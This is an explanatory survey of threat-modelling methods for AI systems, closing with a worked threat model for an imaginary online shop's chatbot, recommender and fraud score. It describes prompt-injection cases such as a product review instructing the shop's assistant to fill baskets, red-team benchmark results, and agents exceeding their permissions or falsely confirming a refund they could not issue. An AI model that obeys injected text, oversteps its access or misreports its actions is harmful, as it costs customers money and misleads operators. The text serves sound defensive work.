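Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019) extended the threat model to training data. It advised teams to assume an attacker might have compromised the data or its supplier, and listed questions about attacks such as poisoning, evasion and membership inference. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS, which began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and others. ATLAS groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, and includes case studies.

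Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI (2021) starts from the assets involved in collecting data, training a model and running it. As Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe the method, the team works out how each asset could fail and which security property the failure would break. Fake customers, for example, would violate the authenticity of a table of shoppers' ratings. This approach suits recommenders better than most later methods do, but it offers less to a team that rents a language model and trains nothing.

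### The model as a possible attacker

By 2024 many applications let language models read private data and call other programs. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an article for the security company NCC Group, Brauchler (2024) proposed treating the model as a potential threat actor. Anyone who can get text into the model's context may be able to control it, so a team should deny the model access to anything they would withhold from an attacker.

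This can help even when nobody is attacking. In one of Brauchler's examples, a factory relies on a model to stop production when conditions threaten workers' lives. The factory can keep the model, but ordinary code should also check for known dangerous conditions and stop the machines if the model fails to. False alarms matter less than missed dangers, and engineers can reduce them by adjusting the model.

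### Catalogues for language models and agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications that use language models. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition. The list also includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more access or independence than its job requires. In December 2025 OWASP added a list for agentic applications, in which models plan and take actions. It includes tool misuse, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another.

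The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project, recommends the language-model list for quick awareness but warns that the list is deliberately incomplete. The Exchange's decision tree includes questions about who trains the model, who runs it, what data the application adds to its input and whether it can trigger actions. Each answer points to threats that might apply, and the team then drops those that would do no harm in its case. For example, if the training data isn't sensitive, the team can ignore attacks meant to recover it.

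The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a common vocabulary for attacks. It separates predictive AI from generative AI and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in the same year, divides an agentic system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents the system interacts with. Teams using it look for threats within each layer and for attacks that cross several.

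Under Microsoft's 2026 guidance, teams first list what they want to protect, including less tangible assets such as users' trust and the correctness of answers. They then trace how the application assembles the model's context, because outside text can gain influence each time the program retrieves, rewrites or stores it. They also decide what the system must never do.

| Method or catalogue | What the team supplies | What the team gets | Where it helps least |
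|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | Answers about data and models | Known attacks and defences | Assistants with tools |
| MITRE ATLAS | Knowledge of its own system | Attack techniques and cases | Deciding how to run an assessment |
| Mauri and Damiani | Data and model assets | Ways each asset can fail | Rented models |
| Brauchler | Everything the model can reach | Access to remove or restrict | Recommenders, wrong answers |
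| OWASP's two lists | Knowledge of the application | Common risks, with advice | Features without a language model |
| NIST taxonomy | The type of model and attacker | Shared names for attacks and defences | Ordinary software flaws |
| MAESTRO | A description of each layer | Threats within and across layers | Small features with one model |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Answers to its questions | A shortlist of threats and controls | Recommenders |
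| Microsoft, 2026 | Assets, data sources and tools | Forbidden actions and response plans | Teams that need a detailed attack list |

Recommenders get the least help from these methods. The two OWASP lists cover them only if they contain a language model. The Exchange covers every type of AI, but its decision tree has no question about ranking. Its guidance for teams that train their own models does include data poisoning, either inside the development environment or in data from a third party. Fake customers don't fit either case well, because they send their data through the shop's normal pages without breaking into anything. A team with a recommender could add its own questions about who can create the behaviour the system learns from, how far one account can move a ranking, and what a change in a public list reveals about one person.

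### A hostile review under two methods

Suppose a stranger reviews a blender on the online shop and includes an instruction for the shop's assistant to add a more expensive blender to the reader's basket. Brauchler uses a similar example, in which reviews make an assistant misuse a customer's session. The table compares what a team might record using plain STRIDE with what it might record if it treated the model as a threat actor.

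| | STRIDE, one element at a time | Model as a threat actor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of the six threats affects this element? | What could an attacker do with the model's access? |
| Finding | Elevation of privilege: the reviewer gains the customer's right to fill the basket | The model can fill baskets and read addresses and past orders |
| Likely control | Ask the customer to confirm each item | Have a separate model, with no tools, summarise the reviews |
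| Remaining risk | Similar attacks the team did not think of | A false summary |

With STRIDE, the team finds the attack only if its diagram shows reviews flowing into the model's context. Nothing looks wrong at the review database, since a customer has posted a review from their own account. The second method does not depend on anyone thinking of reviews, but the team learns less from it about who might attack and how.

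Brauchler's design came before the similar dual-model design in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' list. The shop's code inserts the summary into the finished reply, so the model that writes to the customer never receives the summary.

If the stranger instead created fake customers to push the blender up the recommendations, neither method would help much. STRIDE does not fit because the fake customers break no access rule. Treating the recommender as hostile would reveal that it can show any product to anyone, which it is designed to do.

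### Three methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three extended methods on a real system at a small company. They narrowed 337 papers down to eight and picked three methods from 2024:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets under data, model, environment and process, and provides a list of STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn organises threats by whether they attack the dataset, the model or the input.
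- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds AI assets, such as prompts, to the diagram. It uses MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange to suggest threats.

The company's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Its diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. The paper lists three components that use a language model, but the analysis covers four AI-assisted processes and the data going in and out of them. The researchers matched each method's findings to OWASP's ten risks for language models, one of which did not apply to this system.

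| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (overuse of the model) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
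| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System-prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The best two methods therefore covered four of nine risks. The AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection in a system that reads emails from strangers, although the framework came out about two years after the attack got its name.

A lack of knowledge explains the supply-chain result less well. The company uses models hosted by Microsoft, and one of ThreatFinderAI's sources, the OWASP AI Exchange, covers tampering by or through a supplier. But none of the three methods lets analysts draw supply-chain parts such as outside software libraries. People who work through a diagram piece by piece will tend to miss whatever is not on it, even with a good catalogue to consult.

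Seven members of the development team then read a report of the results and rated each method on seven measures, including usefulness and effort. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. ADMIn did worse than the other two on several, possibly because one of its three categories covers attacks on models, which this company does not build. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve human behaviour. One developer wrote about leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The team wanted templates, a short training session and a link to its existing task-tracking system.

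These results come from one system and a small group, and the developers rated the methods without using them. The researchers also had to judge which findings matched which OWASP risks, and they left out doubtful matches, so a "miss" may sometimes reflect different wording. More importantly for the dispute over STRIDE, they did not include plain STRIDE in the comparison. They also did not check how many of the threats the system was vulnerable to.

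### A test with known flaws

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested threat-modelling tools on two applications built with deliberate flaws for people to practise finding. One was a cloud application with seven known flaws. The other was a fictional bank with 63, including ten in its AI customer support.

They compared Microsoft's free tool, which uses STRIDE, with their own, ThreMoLIA. ThreMoLIA uses GPT-5 and retrieves entries from STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's lists and other catalogues. An expert counted a flaw as found if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. On the cloud application, ThreMoLIA found all seven flaws and Microsoft's tool found four. The table shows the results for the bank.

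| Tool | AI support flaws found (of 10) | Other flaws found (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 0 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, two configurations combined | 10 | 48 |

ThreMoLIA found 23 more flaws than Microsoft's tool, but only ten of those involved AI. The AI catalogues cannot easily explain the other 13, so part of the gain probably came from using a capable language model. In its best configurations, ThreMoLIA also received extra project documents. With only the diagram, it still found 46 of the 63 flaws, while Microsoft's tool found 35.

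Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, so a tool could improve its score by listing many threats. They renamed both applications in case GPT-5 had seen them in training, but the model might still have recognised the designs. Still, the zero for Microsoft's tool is a useful warning to teams that rely on such software to threat-model a chatbot.

### A chatbot before and after treatment

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, gave their method the same name as Mauri and Damiani's, but it works differently. It keeps STRIDE's six letters and gives each a meaning for AI:

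| STRIDE category | New meaning |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a trusted model or service |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data from a model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting the computers that run a model |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting around a model's safety rules |

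The new meanings alert people to attacks they might not know, but they can also lead people to overlook others. A team that read the fourth row literally would miss EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, because it stole information from company documents rather than training data.

The method was tested on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model. Fifty attacks were written for the test, ten of each of five types, and each was tried three times. Two reviewers judged whether the chatbot had left its permitted role, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. At first, 80% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 15% after formatting codes were removed from retrieved documents and markers were put around the emails.

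The experiment shows that the two fixes helped this chatbot against these attacks. It is weak evidence for the method, because nobody used a rival method on the same system, and a developer who had read any recent advice on prompt injection might have tried the same fixes. An attacker could also adapt to the markers. Some of the reported percentages are puzzling, because each type of attack had 30 runs and a success rate of 85% would mean 25.5 successes.

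### Attack trees for a healthcare assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses attack-defence trees to show how an attacker might combine separate threats, which a list does not show. Each tree has the attacker's goal at the top, the steps that could lead to it below, and the defences next to the steps they make harder.

One study modelled an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside services such as translators. It drew on the same researchers' earlier STRIDE analysis, which had eight trust boundaries, and built attack trees for three goals: interfering with treatment, stealing records and making records unavailable. Each path has two stages, in which the attacker first gains a foothold and then uses it.

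To score a step, they found a similar published software flaw and took its rating from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for the severity of flaws. They calculated:

ease of attack = 8.22 × reach × simplicity × privileges × user involvement

Each factor is a fixed number that is higher when the attack is easier, such as when it works over the internet or needs no login. If any one of several steps is enough, the attacker picks the easiest, so the tree uses the highest score. If the attacker must complete several steps, the tree uses the lowest score.

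For prompt injection, the first stage has five alternatives.

| How the attacker controls what reaches the model | Ease of attack |
|---|---|
| Take over a user's device | 3.89 |
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 |
| Act as a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 |

The easiest scores 3.89, as does the injection itself, so the whole path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the harm to treatment gives 7.49, which the system rounds up to 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the score with different defences and rated each one's cost from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

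| Defences | Score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to known devices | 6.5 | 3 |
| Strengthen all five points of entry | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and separate the model's inputs | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Strengthen all five, and have a person approve serious actions | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Cleaning the inputs achieves much of the reduction at a lower minimum cost, which is useful for a team with little money. Human approval then appears to add nothing, because the tree's score depends only on the harder of the two stages. But if an attacker had an independent 30% chance at each stage, the chance of completing both would be 9%, and making either stage harder would lower it. Nagaraja and Bahsi see the lack of further reduction as a way to avoid paying twice for protection, though they still recommend approval as a last resort. In medicine, a second safeguard seems worth more than this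 score reflects.

The tree also makes indirect prompt injection depend on one of the five footholds. The attacker at Bunq used none of them and only had to send a two-cent transfer with a message. In the healthcare system, someone could likewise get text to the model by editing an outside medical database, without touching a user's account, device or connection. Better defences against all five footholds would do little to stop that person, so the fall from 7.5 to 5.3 overstates the protection.

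*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a companion study, treats data flows inside a trust boundary as secure because the components there trust one another. This saves work, but a misplaced boundary can then hide an attack completely. Both studies model the risks on paper, and their scores do not measure how often attacks succeed.

### Ranking threats when almost everything is serious

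Thirteen of the 15 attack paths in the healthcare trees scored 7.5 before any defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choice of serious goals and systems open to the internet, and to a scoring scale with few steps. They advise teams to look at how much each defence lowers the score. That helps in choosing defences for one path, but a manager still can't tell from the scores which of the 13 paths to deal with first.

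The usual way to rank threats is to multiply likelihood by impact. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate both from 1 to 5 and call a result of 5 or less "low". A catastrophic attack that requires great skill would score 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a trivial fault that anyone can cause. Microsoft's advice to rank threats by impact alone avoids this result. Likelihood then determines the response. People can handle a rare, severe failure case by case, but a frequent one needs an automatic control.

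But teams still have to put their work in order. The OWASP AI Exchange continues to combine likelihood and impact, and takes account of motive, access and the attacker's risk of getting caught. Suppose the shop's assistant gives 200,000 answers a day and has two faults:

| Fault | Frequency | Cases per day | Cost per case | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's address | 1 in 1,000,000 answers | 0.2 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
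| States the wrong deadline for returns | 1 in 1,000 answers | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |

Microsoft's rule ranks the address leak first, while expected daily cost ranks the wrong deadline first. Ranking by daily cost works for accidents if the costs are realistic. It works less well for attacks, because a criminal who learns how to trigger the leak can do so thousands of times a day, which can't be predicted from past frequency. A reasonable compromise is to decide by impact which threats nobody may dismiss, then order the rest by expected daily cost. The shop could fix the deadline error first with a simple check against its returns policy, as long as someone is also working on the leak.

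### Extend STRIDE, replace it or contain the model

The case for keeping STRIDE is that most AI attacks still cross a boundary between people with different rights. If a diagram shows strangers' text entering a model's context and the model's output leading to an action, an analyst can describe the result as tampering, disclosure or elevation of privilege. STRIDE's six categories are also easier to remember than a catalogue that changes every year. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences, reinterprets STRIDE's categories for language models, and applies them to several types of application. Brauchler also argues that AI applications do not necessarily need new security practices.

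The bank test is evidence against relying on a STRIDE tool, but it does not show whether a skilled person with a good diagram would have missed the same ten flaws. The healthcare studies suggest that STRIDE can accommodate AI threats, although Nagaraja and Bahsi also used MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list. To settle this, researchers would need to give two similar groups the same detailed diagram and let only one use an AI catalogue.

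Supporters of separate catalogues can reply that people rarely find attacks they have never heard of. Someone who knows STRIDE well may not guess that a model can leak its training data, or that a sentence in a PDF can act as a command. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Their software reads a system's diagram and suggests threats. They trained and tested its image-reading models on about 1,200 artificial diagrams, so good results there would be weak evidence that the software works on the untidy diagrams real teams draw.

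The developers' comments and the ten AI flaws at the bank both support using a catalogue. But catalogues become outdated, and in the industrial comparison even a tool with access to current ones left five of nine risks uncovered. A seventh category may also become a catch-all for anything involving AI, and a team would then learn less from it about what has gone wrong than from the original six.

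The argument for containment is that no list will ever be complete, whereas a team can usually find out what its model has access to. OWASP AI Exchange tells teams to assume that some injections will get past training and filters, and to limit the damage. The successful tests of FIDES and Flowsh support containment more directly than any of the studies above support a catalogue, although someone still had to decide which data was private and which actions were serious.

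Containment measures such as removing a system's tools help less when the output itself is the harm. Air Canada's chatbot needed no tools to give a grieving customer the wrong rule. A recommender has no tools to remove either, but a shop can limit how much any one account can affect its rankings.

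## A worked threat model for one application

The online shop in this example is imaginary, as are all its figures. It now sells goods from thousands of outside sellers and has five million support conversations a day. It plans to add four features: a support chatbot that can see orders and issue refunds, a product description generator, a recommender, and a fraud score for refund claims.

### Where the data goes

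- For the chatbot, the shop's program takes the buyer's identity from the login. It fetches the buyer's orders, the courier's records, the product description and the returns policy, and sends them with the conversation to a company that runs the model. The reply goes to the buyer's screen, and any request for a refund goes to a separate refund program.
- For a description, the seller supplies notes and a photograph. The generator combines them with the shop's product record and recent reviews. The result goes on the public product page, which the chatbot also reads.
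- The recommender learns each night from purchases, clicks and ratings, then fills the lists on product pages and in emails.
- The refund program sends the fraud score each claim, along with the age of the buyer's account, payment details and past claims. It pays claims with a low score at once and sends the rest to staff.

If each team drew only its own feature, no diagram would show that descriptions reach the chatbot, or that a claim the chatbot handles badly can affect the buyer's next fraud score.

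### Four questions for each feature

| Feature | Who can write what it reads or learns from? | What can it see that the requester may not? | Where does its output go? | Who relies on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Buyers, sellers, couriers, staff | Other buyers' orders, if its access is too broad | Buyer's screen, refund program | Buyers, refund staff |
| Description generator | Sellers, reviewers | Reviews that moderators have rejected | Product pages, chatbot | Buyers |
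| Recommender | Anyone with an account | Everyone's purchases | Public lists, emails | Buyers, honest sellers |
| Fraud score | Buyers, couriers, the chatbot | Other buyers' fraud records | Refund program, staff queue | Refund staff |

Teams can easily underestimate how many people write text that a chatbot reads. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests of live support systems, some of which treated public comments as company policy and a forged approval as genuine. This is another reason for the shop's chatbot to take policy only from pages that the shop's own staff wrote.

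Access can also be broader than anyone intended. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month-long test of two workplace assistants that used a service account's wide permissions instead of those of the person asking. The shop's order lookup avoids this by taking the buyer's identity from the login.

The chatbot's output goes to a program as well as a person. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* reports that a researcher got a replica of a real customer-service bot to email him a customer database. He pointed out that such systems often filter what enters and leaves the conversation, but not what passes between the model and its tools. In the shop's system, the refund program filters what the chatbot sends it.

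Buyers will rely on the chatbot's answers as statements of the shop's policy, as Air Canada's customer did. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented.

### The threat table

The letters stand for STRIDE's six categories.

| Feature | Asset | Attacker | Entry point | STRIDE | Control | Test | Owner |
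|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Refund money | Buyer with a false story | Chat | E | Refund rules in code | False claims, paired with honest ones | Payments |
| Chatbot | Refund money | Thief with a stolen login | Chat | S | Refunds to the original card only | Requests for a new card | Payments |
| Chatbot | Buyer's right to a refund | Seller | Product description | T | Buyer states the reason on a form | Planted descriptions | Support |
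| Chatbot | Other buyers' addresses | Buyer | Order number | I | Lookup tied to the login | Requests for others' orders | Accounts |
| Chatbot | Private chats | Thief inside a supplier | Copied prompts | I | Fewer fields sent | Planted keys | Security |
| Chatbot | Safe, correct advice | None needed | Ordinary question | None fits | Answers written by staff | Questions with known answers | Support |
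| Generator | Truthful descriptions | Fake buyers | Reviews | None fits | Facts from the product record only | Planted reviews | Catalogue |
| Generator | Budget | Seller | Bulk requests | D | Daily limits | Simulated flood | Catalogue |
| Recommender | Honest rankings | Fake buyers | Purchases, ratings | None fits | Cap on each account's influence | Simulated fake buyers | Recommendations |
| Recommender | Buyers' purchases | Stranger | Public lists | I | Sensitive products left out | Guesses about test accounts | Recommendations |
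| Fraud score | Refund money | Refund fraudster | Many small claims | None fits | Random human checks | Old frauds, slightly altered | Fraud |
| Fraud score | Honest buyer's refund | None needed | Unusual claim | None fits | Appeal to a person | Wrong scores planted in the queue | Fraud |

An analyst using STRIDE alone could have produced the seven rows that have a letter. The analyst would find the stolen login, the order number and the bulk requests from a diagram of almost any shop. They would find the false story and the seller's description only if the diagram showed that both reach a model that can request refunds, and the thief inside a supplier only if it included the supplier. The public lists are the easiest to miss, because the shop means to publish them and so they don't look like a leak.

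The other five rows came from the four questions. Fake buyers break no access rule, and a fraudster who spreads out small claims may enter every payment detail accurately. The chatbot can give bad advice, and the fraud score can flag an honest buyer, without any attack.

AWS recommends that the people closest to building and running a feature own its threat model, with help from a security team, so each row has one owner. It also suggests numbering the controls, because a control listed against many threats is probably worth building first. At this shop, the refund program is probably the one to build first, because it enforces the controls against the false story, the stolen login and the seller's description.

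### A description that blocks refunds

The shop refunds faulty goods for two years and takes the money from the seller. If a buyer has merely changed their mind, it refunds them only within 14 days. A dishonest seller could exploit the difference:

1. The seller knows that a batch of blenders has bad bearings. In the notes for the description generator, the seller writes that a grinding noise is normal.
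2. The generator puts a sentence about the motor's "robust sound" on the product page.
3. Two months later, a buyer tells the chatbot that the blender grinds. The chatbot reads the description, concludes that nothing is wrong, and records the claim as a change of mind.
4. The refund program applies the 14-day limit and refuses to pay.
5. The fraud score counts the refusal against the buyer's next claim.

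The catalogue team would see a normal description, the payments team a correctly applied rule, and the fraud team a refused claim. A prompt injection filter would find nothing either, because the seller gave no instruction.

The shop can interrupt this chain of events at several points. The buyer can choose the refund reason on a form, so the model never sets it. Staff can decide disputed faults by examining the returned blender, and the fraud score can count only claims that staff judged dishonest. These changes also make it easier for a dishonest buyer to claim a fault, so staff need to inspect the blender before the shop pays.

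### Fake buyers who reach two features

In the second chain, a seller creates 200 fake buyer accounts and uses each one to buy a cheap blender and leave a five-star review saying it is silent. The recommender starts to show the blender to more people. The description generator takes in the same reviews and adds that buyers find the blender silent. A real customer now sees a recommendation and a description that seem to support each other, although both come from the same 200 accounts.

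Suppose 1,000 people a day used to see the blender and 2% bought it. The fake purchases raise the number who see it to 3,000, and the new sentence raises the share who buy it to 3%.

| What the fake buyers changed | Sales per day | Extra sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 × 2% = 20 | – |
| Recommendations only | 3,000 × 2% = 60 | 40 |
| Description only | 1,000 × 3% = 30 | 10 |
| Both | 3,000 × 3% = 90 | 70 |

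If each team measured only its own feature, the two teams would expect 50 extra sales in total and miss the other 20. The real purchases then become training data, so the recommender may keep promoting the blender after the fake buyers stop.

Deleting the fake accounts' ratings would therefore undo only part of the damage. The shop also has to rewrite every description that used their reviews, which it can do only if it recorded which reviews each description used. It may also need to leave out the blender's real sales from that period, even though this discards some honest evidence.

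### Failures at five million conversations a day

Suppose that once in a million conversations, the chatbot tells a buyer to free a jammed blade without first unplugging the blender:

5,000,000 conversations × 1/1,000,000 = 5 dangerous replies a day

That is 1,825 dangerous replies a year. If one in a hundred of those buyers gets hurt, the shop causes about 18 injuries a year. To expect no more than one dangerous reply a year, the shop would need a failure rate below one in 1.8 billion.

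Averages are more useful for accidents than for attacks, so the table ranks three threats by the harm each could do on a bad day, such as one when a story that gets people refunds spreads online.

| Rank | Threat | A bad day | Loss | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous advice | 5 replies | An injury about every 20 days | No |
| 2 | False stories win refunds | 5,000 refunds of $60 | $300,000 | Rarely |
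| 3 | Descriptions block valid refunds | 300 refunds of $60 | $18,000 | Yes, if it finds the buyers |

Dangerous advice ranks first because, even if injuries are rare, nobody can reverse them. False stories rank second because the shop loses the money at once and nothing yet limits the total. Blocked refunds rank third because they cost less and the shop can search its records and repay people. They still rank above a slow-loading page or a clumsy description because the affected buyers may never learn that the shop owed them money.

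### Design changes

Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature that they cannot defend without unacceptable harm. That applies to repair advice, so the shop can require the chatbot to show only answers written by staff and never compose its own instructions for fixing an appliance. The chatbot might still fail to recognise a repair question, so ordinary code should add a line about unplugging the appliance to every conversation about a product with blades. The code uses the product record to decide when to add the line, so it appears even when the model has misunderstood the question.

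The model can only request a refund, and the refund program decides whether to issue it. The program checks that the order belongs to the logged-in user, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the money will go back to the original card. For returned goods, the program also waits until staff have inspected them.

A buyer who says a parcel never arrived has nothing to return. The shop normally pays 500 such claims a day, or $30,000. If it stops automatic payment at $45,000 a day and sends later claims to staff, it can lose at most that much a day to false claims, plus whatever staff wrongly approve. Honest buyers who claim after the shop reaches the limit will have to wait.

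Experiments suggest that checks in code offer limited protection. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer pressed six models for things that a shop's written policy forbade, such as a refund on a new gift card sent to an outside email address. Failure rates ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. Checking each proposed change in code cut the average from 39% to 31%.

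Not all of those failures were unauthorised refunds, since a model also failed if it resisted the customer but did not complete a permitted alternative. But the checks had access only to the proposed action, the database and earlier tool results, so they could miss a violation that was evident only in the conversation. The shop should therefore base refunds on facts that a buyer cannot change by talking, such as the courier's delivery record.

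Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried a second model that read the whole conversation before allowing an action. It cut failures slightly more than the code checks did, by 9.4 points compared with 8.4. They then used a score that gives credit for refusing a forbidden request only to the extent that the model also completes matching honest ones. The code checks raised that score by 8.6 points and the second model raised it by 2.0, so the code checks seem the better first choice.

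Failures rose by 17 points on average when the customer first made an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation. Repeating the policy before the attack did not help either of the two models the researchers tried it on. The shop can instead start each refund claim in a fresh context, so that earlier exchanges don't affect it.

The refund program should also write the confirmation. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks an agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of the agent's tools can issue one. If the shop's chatbot falsely confirmed a refund, the buyer would wait for money that nobody had sent.

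Some risk will remain, and MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, a published threat model of a similar support assistant, covers it in a separate phase. For this shop, the entry might record that a false story could still cost $45,000 in a day, and which manager accepted that risk.

### What 300 clean tests establish

The payments team sets a pass rate before testing. The chatbot must handle all 300 different dishonest refund requests correctly, and at least 285 of 300 matching honest ones. The test includes honest requests because a chatbot that refused everybody would otherwise pass.

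Several studies suggest what to include. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* has a test in which the customer has written on the ticket that staff promised a full refund. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried 100 scripts across ten kinds of customer service. Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts worked most consistently, though Zhang scored only first replies and did not connect any tools. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, found that attackers who planned around the company's policy did better than those who used tactics such as emotional manipulation. The shop publishes its returns policy, so attackers can read it, and the shop's testers should use it too.

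If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 trials:

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% |

A clean result is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but a chatbot that fails once in a thousand requests would also produce one about three times in four. In general, *n* clean trials put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate, with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a rate of 1% at that confidence level takes 299 trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes more than 2,995.

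Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. If dishonest buyers make 1,000 attempts on an ordinary day, a 1% rate costs the shop ten refunds, or $600. But if 20,000 conversations a day concern jammed blades, a 1% rate means 200 dangerous replies.

By the same rule, showing that fewer than one in a million conversations goes wrong would take about three million clean tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes how to reduce the number of tests by sampling only where failures occur. If dangerous advice arises only in the 20,000 conversations about jammed blades, five failures a day is a rate of one in 4,000, and 12,000 clean tests would be enough. The smaller number depends on that assumption, so the team should also test some questions about other products.

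Trials count in full only if they are independent. Suppose the 300 requests are really 30 stories, each reworded ten times, and the results for each story have a correlation of 0.1. A standard approximation, which Kaur also uses, gives:

300 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 158 effective trials

The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 1.9%. A tester who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. Test requests may also differ from what real buyers send, and if they do, even a clean result from a very large test is weak evidence about the live chatbot.

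The team should repeat each request, because a model may refuse once and agree the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single runs of a small model agreed with the majority result of 20 runs on about 92.5% of prompts. With three runs, agreement rose to 95%. For refunds, the shop should run each request three times and count the test as failed if the attacker succeeds in any run, since a thief needs only one success. Running 300 requests three times each does not give 900 independent trials.

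Published results need the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

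A team can learn more from a limited number of tests by measuring how close each one comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the worst case among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are too imprecise to certify the shop's chatbot, but the method could show which requests to fix first.

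### Monitoring and switching off

Random checks would almost never find the dangerous replies. A reviewer who read 1,000 conversations a day would find a one-in-a-million failure about once every 1,000 days. A program should search every reply for words such as "blade" and "jammed", and send staff any that contain repair instructions the staff did not write. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the replies were safe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a medical trial reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed, and for how long.

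The shop can look for blocked refunds by comparing refusal rates across similar products. If it refuses 30% of claims for one blender and 5% for similar ones, someone should read that blender's description. It can look for false stories by tracking the number of missing-parcel claims per hour. Microsoft suggests judging such monitoring by whether misuse is found in the logs or mainly through users' reports.

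Each feature needs its own switch, so that a fault in one does not force the shop to close the others.

| What the shop turns off | When | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refunds for missing parcels | Claims reach twice the usual hourly number | A form, with staff deciding |
| Chatbot's answers about faults | Staff confirm one dangerous reply | The manufacturer's manual |
| Description generator | More than 1% of sampled descriptions contradict the product record | The last approved descriptions |
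| Recommender | Staff find a group of fake buyers | A version saved before they joined |
| Fraud score | Staff overturn more than 20% of sampled scores | Fixed rules and more human checks |

The support manager on duty should be able to use these switches without waiting for an engineer. The shop also has to check that its staff can handle the claims that the switches send to them. If one employee can decide 50 claims a day, ten can handle the usual 500 missing parcels. If a false story brings 5,000 more in one day, they would need 11 days to clear the queue. The shop could train other staff in advance, or start with claims from buyers who have long, ordinary purchase histories. A rehearsal twice a year would show whether the switches work and whether staff remember where to find them.

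### Changes that reopen the threat model

AWS advises teams to decide in advance what will trigger a review, such as a new feature that changes data flows or new information about attacks. At this shop, four kinds of change should do so:

- With a new tool, the chatbot could do more harm. If it could change a delivery address, a thief with a stolen login could redirect a parcel, and sending refunds only to the original card would not help.
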